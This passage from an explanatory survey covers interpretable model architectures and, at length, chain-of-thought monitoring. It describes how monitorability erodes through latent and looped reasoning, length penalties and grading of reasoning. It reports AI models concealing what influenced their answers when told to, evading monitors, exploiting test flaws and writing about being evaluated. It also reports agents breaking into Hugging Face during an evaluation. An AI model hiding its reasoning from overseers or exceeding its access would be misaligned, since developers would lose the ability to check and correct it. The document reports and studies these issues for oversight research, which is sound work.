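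The sparse model needed eight times as many feed-forward neurons as the dense one to reach the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues hope that MoE layers could provide this width with little computation. Their own layer can't, because it has to calculate every neuron's input before selecting the eight to keep. A router saves computation by selecting neurons before calculating their inputs, but it can only select whole groups.

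Mack and colleagues' ParityTransformer is larger, with versions of 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Before each feed-forward layer, it rewrites the token's vector as a combination of a few features from a very large fixed list. The processor calculates each feature's direction, a pattern of plus and minus signs, from the feature's number. It therefore doesn't need to load even very rare features from slow memory, as it would with a learned list. The model searches the list as a hierarchy and scores only the features that branch from those already active.

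The ParityTransformer's features did at least as well as those of a sparse autoencoder on probing tests, and better when researchers used them to steer the output. The later layers receive only these features, so the model must use them. But Mack and colleagues estimate that the 1.3-billion-parameter version costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as a dense model of similar ability. The dense comparison model reached about the same loss after 3 billion tokens as the ParityTransformer did after 20 billion. Training with sparse weights costs far more, but an 8- to 14-fold increase is still large for a company whose training run takes months. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists model size and training cost as unsolved problems for weight-sparse models.

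| Design | Model tested | Readability | Computation for similar ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | Eight-layer chess model | Reconstruction 0.84, against 0.73 for ordinary experts | About the same |
| Sparse Transformer | Five layers, children's stories | Descriptions 87% accurate, against 61% for a dense model | Eight times as many feed-forward neurons |
| ParityTransformer | 1.3 billion parameters | Matches or exceeds a sparse autoencoder | 8 to 14 times (training) |
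| Weight-sparse transformer | Eight layers, Python code | Circuits 16 times smaller than in dense models | 100 to 1,000 times |

### What a standard model could borrow

Weight-sparse transformers allow the best account of how a model reaches an answer, and ordinary experts allow nothing comparable. The advantage of purpose-built designs is much smaller at sizes developers would consider using. MoE-X improves on ordinary experts in one of its two chess scores and ties in the other. Herbst and colleagues present their probing results as evidence that standard experts already have the properties these designs try to produce. Their method favored experts, but the chess comparison also suggests that an ordinary MoE layer already provides much of the benefit.

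Making models easier to interpret has not yet made it easier to remove knowledge from them. Deleting a small circuit can stop a model from closing quotations correctly, but a body of knowledge such as virology consists of many facts and skills. GRAM, which is also purpose-built, allows removal with modest overhead because it adds whole blocks of neurons and leaves the rest of the layer dense.

ReLU experts are the easiest idea to adopt. They need no new hardware and barely change the training code, and Yang and colleagues started their chess version from an already trained dense model. Since most of the neurons output zero, software might be able to skip some of the computation. The obstacle is that current MoE models typically use gated functions, which multiply two sets of neuron values. In the chess test, a gated dense layer had the lowest loss of all the models but also the lowest coverage,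 and its reconstruction score was well below that of the ordinary dense model. If that holds for language models, developers have already given up some interpretability for slightly better predictions, which would fit the erosion argument. Comparing gated and ReLU experts in an otherwise identical model with a few billion parameters would show how large this tradeoff is.

Developers are also moving towards more and smaller experts for their own reasons, which brings standard models a little closer to Monet. They will probably stop when experts become too small to keep processors busy, well before each expert handles a single concept. Gao and colleagues suggest a weight-sparse MoE model, in which the weights inside each expert are also sparse. They expect this combination to help with both speed and readability. The router would skip whole experts efficiently, but current processors would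 still handle the scattered zeros inside the selected experts inefficiently.

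## Chain-of-thought monitoring as a parallel case

The handles described so far are parts of a network, whereas chain of thought is text in which a model writes out its reasoning. Developers trained models to reason in writing because it made them more capable. Reasoning that overseers could read was a by-product, like the boundaries between experts. Several developers have since said they want to keep it, so chain of thought shows what can happen to a by-product that developers value.

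### Why hard tasks need written reasoning

A transformer does a limited amount of sequential computation for each token. The token's vector passes through the blocks once, in order. Attention lets a block use vectors from earlier tokens, but only as they were before any later block processed them, so information cannot return from a late block to an early one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 blocks, so no calculation in it can run through more than 61 blocks in sequence before the model produces a token, however long the prompt is.

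Writing a token gets around this limit, because the token that comes out at the top of the stack becomes the input at the bottom for the next pass. Suppose a calculation has 200 steps, each of which needs the previous step's result and takes one block. A 61-block model needs at least four passes, so it has to write at least three tokens before the answer. In practice it would write many more, because a token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits of information, while the vector that produced it has thousands of numbers.

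Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base much of their case for monitoring on this constraint in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, government and independent research groups. They argue that a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks. People can usually understand the text because the model learned to write from human language. A monitor, typically another language model, can then check the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and the developer can block a suspicious action or have a person review it.

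The way developers train reasoning models also helps monitoring. In reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good results, developers mostly score the outcome and not the reasoning. This training doesn't directly push the reasoning to look harmless, so it may reveal intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Models that exploit a flaw in a test have often said so in their reasoning.

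Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model that has to reason in writing and one that only tends to. The need to write is a firmer basis for monitoring, because it prevents a model from carrying out a plan that takes long reasoning without writing some of it down, whereas a tendency can disappear with further training. Monitoring could still miss a particular plan even when the model has to reason in writing, because the incriminating part might be short enough to stay out of the text, and some dangerous actions may take hardly any reasoning.

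### Why the 2025 paper calls the opportunity fragile

Readable reasoning depends on current training methods, which developers may change for reasons unrelated to readability. Korbak and colleagues describe several ways to lose it. If developers greatly increase reinforcement learning on outcomes, the text could drift away from ordinary language, because the reward does not favour legibility. Developers might also reward the reasoning itself, for example for being short or inoffensive. Training the answer to look good may also change the reasoning, since the same weights produce both. Finally, a model with a new architecture might reason entirely in internal states.

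The paper recommends that developers build good tests of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour) and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. It also recommends that they consider the results when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If monitorability falls during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version.

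Korbak and colleagues think that some training of the reasoning itself might make models much safer, and that a developer could justify a small loss of monitorability in exchange. They make no recommendation about whether to show the reasoning to users. Users might spot problems, but a company whose customers read the reasoning would have legal and reputational motives to train it to look respectable.

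### Rewards and length

The evidence on outcome-based reinforcement learning has changed in the past year. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which studied earlier models, found that on average this training did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully at the scale developers then used. But on tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, the chain of thought grew shorter during training and monitorability fell.

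Another way to study the effect is to measure controllability, which is how often a model obeys an instruction about its own reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word. Low controllability is reassuring, because a model that cannot follow such instructions probably cannot disguise its reasoning either. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026) describes a study in which reinforcement learning on checkable answers cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. But outcome training evidently does not affect every model the same way, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that controllability rose during reinforcement learning in GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. OpenAI is still investigating the increase.

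Rewarding the text directly carries a different risk. A penalty for writing about cheating may teach a model to cheat without writing about it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) treats this as one of the main threats to monitoring. OpenAI found that automated graders had accidentally scored the reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for recent models, and concluded that the mistake had not damaged monitorability. An outside review published by Redwood Research, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agreed with the analysis. But the accident affected only part of the training, so it is weak evidence about what deliberate, sustained grading would do.

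Developers also have reason to want less text, because every token requires another pass through the model. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) cites Little (2026), who concludes that length penalties make reasoning less monitorable. This is consistent with OpenAI's tests of Astra, in which monitors generally did better when the chain of thought was longer.

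### Reasoning in internal states

The most direct threat to chain-of-thought monitoring is latent reasoning, in which the model feeds the vector from its last block back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. This leaves no text for a monitor to read. It also avoids squeezing each intermediate result into the 17 bits of a token, and it can greatly reduce the number of steps.

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared four versions of a one-billion-parameter model to test how much oversight is lost. One answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in internal states. CODI learned mainly to match the internal state that a model that writes its reasoning reaches just before the answer. SIM-CoT also learned to make each internal reasoning state correspond to one written step, using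 a small decoder that can turn the states back into text.

The monitor had to detect when the model relied on a hint. The researchers added a sentence such as "I think the answer is 1020" to a question and counted the model as relying on the hint if its answer changed to match. The hints were always correct. If they had been wrong, a monitor could have detected reliance just by checking whether the answer matched the hint, since the model would rarely have given that answer unaided.

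Without hints, the version with written reasoning solved 61.9% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 55.5% for CODI, 56.1% for SIM-CoT and 25.5% for the version that answered directly. On a set of common-sense questions, written reasoning did worst, at 62.9%, while the others scored between 64% and 68%. At first, the latent models used hints poorly in mathematics, and CODI's accuracy fell to 30.7% when the prompt included the right answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all the models to exploit hints, which raised their accuracy above 93% with a hint and barely changed it without one.

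They then compared monitors that read whatever text was available with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations as it produced its answer. The probe was the most consistent across tasks and kinds of reasoning. In mathematics, monitors that read the written reasoning could match it, because a model that has relied on a hint may write steps that don't lead to its answer. Common-sense questions rarely produce such a mismatch, since several lines of reasoning can support the same answer. Translating the latent states into text and training a monitor on the result closed the gap in mathematics but not in common-sense questions. Monitoring also worked much better on unfamiliar mathematics problems than on unfamiliar common-sense ones.

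Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability in this setting depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is latent. This is encouraging, but the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples of the behaviour it was meant to find. A developer can produce such examples for hints, but not easily for a kind of sabotage nobody has seen yet. Someone reading a chain of thought can notice a problem without training a detector for it. The models were also very small, and their written reasoning in mathematics consisted of a few bare equations.

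### Looped models

A looped model still writes a chain of thought but does more computation before each token. It runs the vector through the same stack of L layers T times, which gives it an effective depth of L × T with no more parameters than a model that uses the stack once. Ouro-2.6B, an open model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally loops four times, for an effective depth of 192. Eight loops would bring the depth to 384. If each of the 200 steps in the earlier example took one layer, the model would need two forward passes with four loops. With eight loops, it would need only one and would not have to write down any intermediate results.

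Wang and colleagues tested whether extra loops make the reasoning harder to monitor. They ran two Ouro models with four, six and eight loops on eight kinds of task. In five, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition the model should take into account. They also repeated every task with instructions to conceal the influence of that information. A monitor then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged it.

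For each question, let p₁ be the share of correct answers with the added information and p₀ the share without it. The added information accounts for at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers. The monitorability score is the share of correct answers that the monitor flags, divided by R, with a maximum of 1. If a model is right on one of four attempts without the guess and on all four with it, R is 0.75. If the monitor flags two of those four, the score is 0.5/0.75, or 0.67.

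Monitorability clearly fell on three of the eight tasks, and only when the prompt asked for concealment. The table shows results for the smaller Ouro model under a direct instruction to conceal.

| Task | Monitorability, 4 loops | Monitorability, 8 loops | Correct answers, 4 → 8 loops | Tokens written, 4 → 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% | 54.0% → 49.0% | 10,276 → 10,592 |
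| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% | 52.4% → 59.3% | 7,082 → 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% | 64.2% → 56.7% | 7,693 → 8,033 |

Models with more loops did not write less, so shorter reasoning cannot explain the decline. Examples from the logic task suggest that with four loops the model worked openly towards the user's guess, while with eight it reached the same answer without mentioning the guess. On the other tasks, monitorability hardly changed.

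The comparison is well controlled, because only the number of loops differs. But eight loops is twice Ouro's default, and a model designed for that depth might behave differently. The logic task had only 50 questions, and Wang and colleagues kept only those on which the guess helped at every depth. Four attempts per question also give only a rough estimate of R.

They also compared another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six non-looped models of similar size or depth. It averaged 78.8% under the instruction to conceal, while the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. Without that instruction, it scored higher than all six. These models differ in training data and much else, so the comparison shows only that looping doesn't always make a model hard to monitor.

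### What OpenAI reported about Astra

These studies drew attention partly because of OpenAI's Astra model. The Information reported in September that Astra used a looped design, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues complained that The Information's article had caused undue alarm and said OpenAI had limited the extent of the looping. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design.

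OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models. Most of the drop occurred because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, Astra was nearly as monitorable as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In two test settings, however, Astra still gave plausible reasons that left out what had influenced it. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but those that saw the full record generally did worse.

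Astra writes less partly because it needs less written reasoning to solve a problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without any written reasoning, using the time a problem takes a person as the measure of difficulty. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, though the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

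Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. In chains of roughly 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded, but it failed to hide reasoning that a task required. OpenAI gave Astra hidden mathematics problems that take 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and a monitor with the full record always noticed when Astra worked on them.

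OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause the rise in controllability, but this leaves open whether they contributed to Astra's ability to work without writing. If so, a design that developers adopt for efficiency would have caused the drop. Otherwise, the drop may have happened because more capable models need fewer written steps, which would be harder for a developer to avoid.

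### A handle that developers chose to protect

Developers do optimise for a safety by-product in this case, contrary to the erosion argument's assumption. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving the monitorability of reasoning a "core goal" of the company's research. For Astra, OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant pressure came from grading the chain of thought directly. This is weaker than a guarantee that graders never see the reasoning, and the earlier accident shows that the rule can fail in practice. But keeping rewards off the text is a deliberate choice to preserve a means of oversight, and nobody has made a comparable choice for the experts in an MoE model.

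Developers also have reasons to keep reading a model's chain of thought, because it helps them find flawed tests and see when the model is exploiting its reward. Monitoring can benefit developers as well as outsiders by preventing expensive incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation while the chain-of-thought monitor was not running. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that the monitor would probably have caught them.

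Even so, chain-of-thought monitoring became less effective. OpenAI guarded against directly rewarding the written reasoning, and the decline seems to have come mainly from the model's growing ability to work without it, an unintended effect like that of local load balancing on experts. Astra fits the erosion argument well because written reasoning became scarcer on tasks that do not require it but stayed detectable on tasks that do.

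OpenAI's results also come close to the most direct test of the argument, because the company has run its monitorability tests on a series of models going back to o1 and o3. Monitorability clearly dropped with Astra, but the company had seen no meaningful decline from reinforcement learning before that, so this is not yet a steady trend. The rise in controllability is more worrying because it has occurred in two successive models.

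OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its tests suggest that Astra is better aligned than Sol. But those tests are harder to trust when the model's reasoning is harder to read. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra wrote about being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples at two high reasoning-effort settings. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo does not treat the low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of alignment. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical essay on LessWrong, praises OpenAI's statements but argues that they seem to play down how much monitorability has been lost. The concern is reasonable, since a developer that relies more on alignment as monitoring weakens is also less able to check it.

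### What protection costs, and whether competitors share it

Monitoring takes computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its monitoring system adds 20% to the computation used to run the models it monitors. That figure includes classifiers that check internal activations and automated investigators that examine actions, so reading the models' reasoning accounts for only part of it.

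Keeping the reasoning readable has a separate cost in compute, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. A developer can often get about the same capability from a smaller model that reasons at length as from a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more inference compute. A developer that protects readable reasoning may also have to give up some of the savings from length penalties and latent reasoning. Nobody has published an estimate of what this would cost a leading developer.

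OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends beyond its training. It has not specified the limit. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. It also says that the company has held back GPT-6.1 Astra while it works to meet its safety standards, but does not single out monitorability as the reason.

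Google DeepMind and Anthropic report similar difficulties. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's assessment that monitoring its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is "more challenging compared to past models", although its reasoning is still legible and no more controllable than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1's reasoning slightly more controllable than an earlier version's. Most leading developers seem to value readable reasoning, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without assurance that competitors will do the same.

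Davies and Bearman think that shared disclosure would give some of that assurance. They scored 21 possible measures and chose five for developers to report:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture;
- how easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4;
- how well it reflects what actually produced the answer, using tests for several kinds of failure;
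- what share of harmful behaviour the monitor misses;
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone.

Their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that no company reports all five, but each of the five has been reported by at least one. The companies use different tests and mostly private data, so their scores are hard to compare or check. OpenAI has published many of its own tests so that other developers can use them. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that disclosure may not be enough, because OpenAI released Astra despite the scrutiny its own figures attracted. They also discuss incentives only for developers in the United States. A foreign competitor that switched to latent reasoning to save money would put pressure on all of those developers.

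Outside researchers are starting to get more access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. Among other things, they will assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
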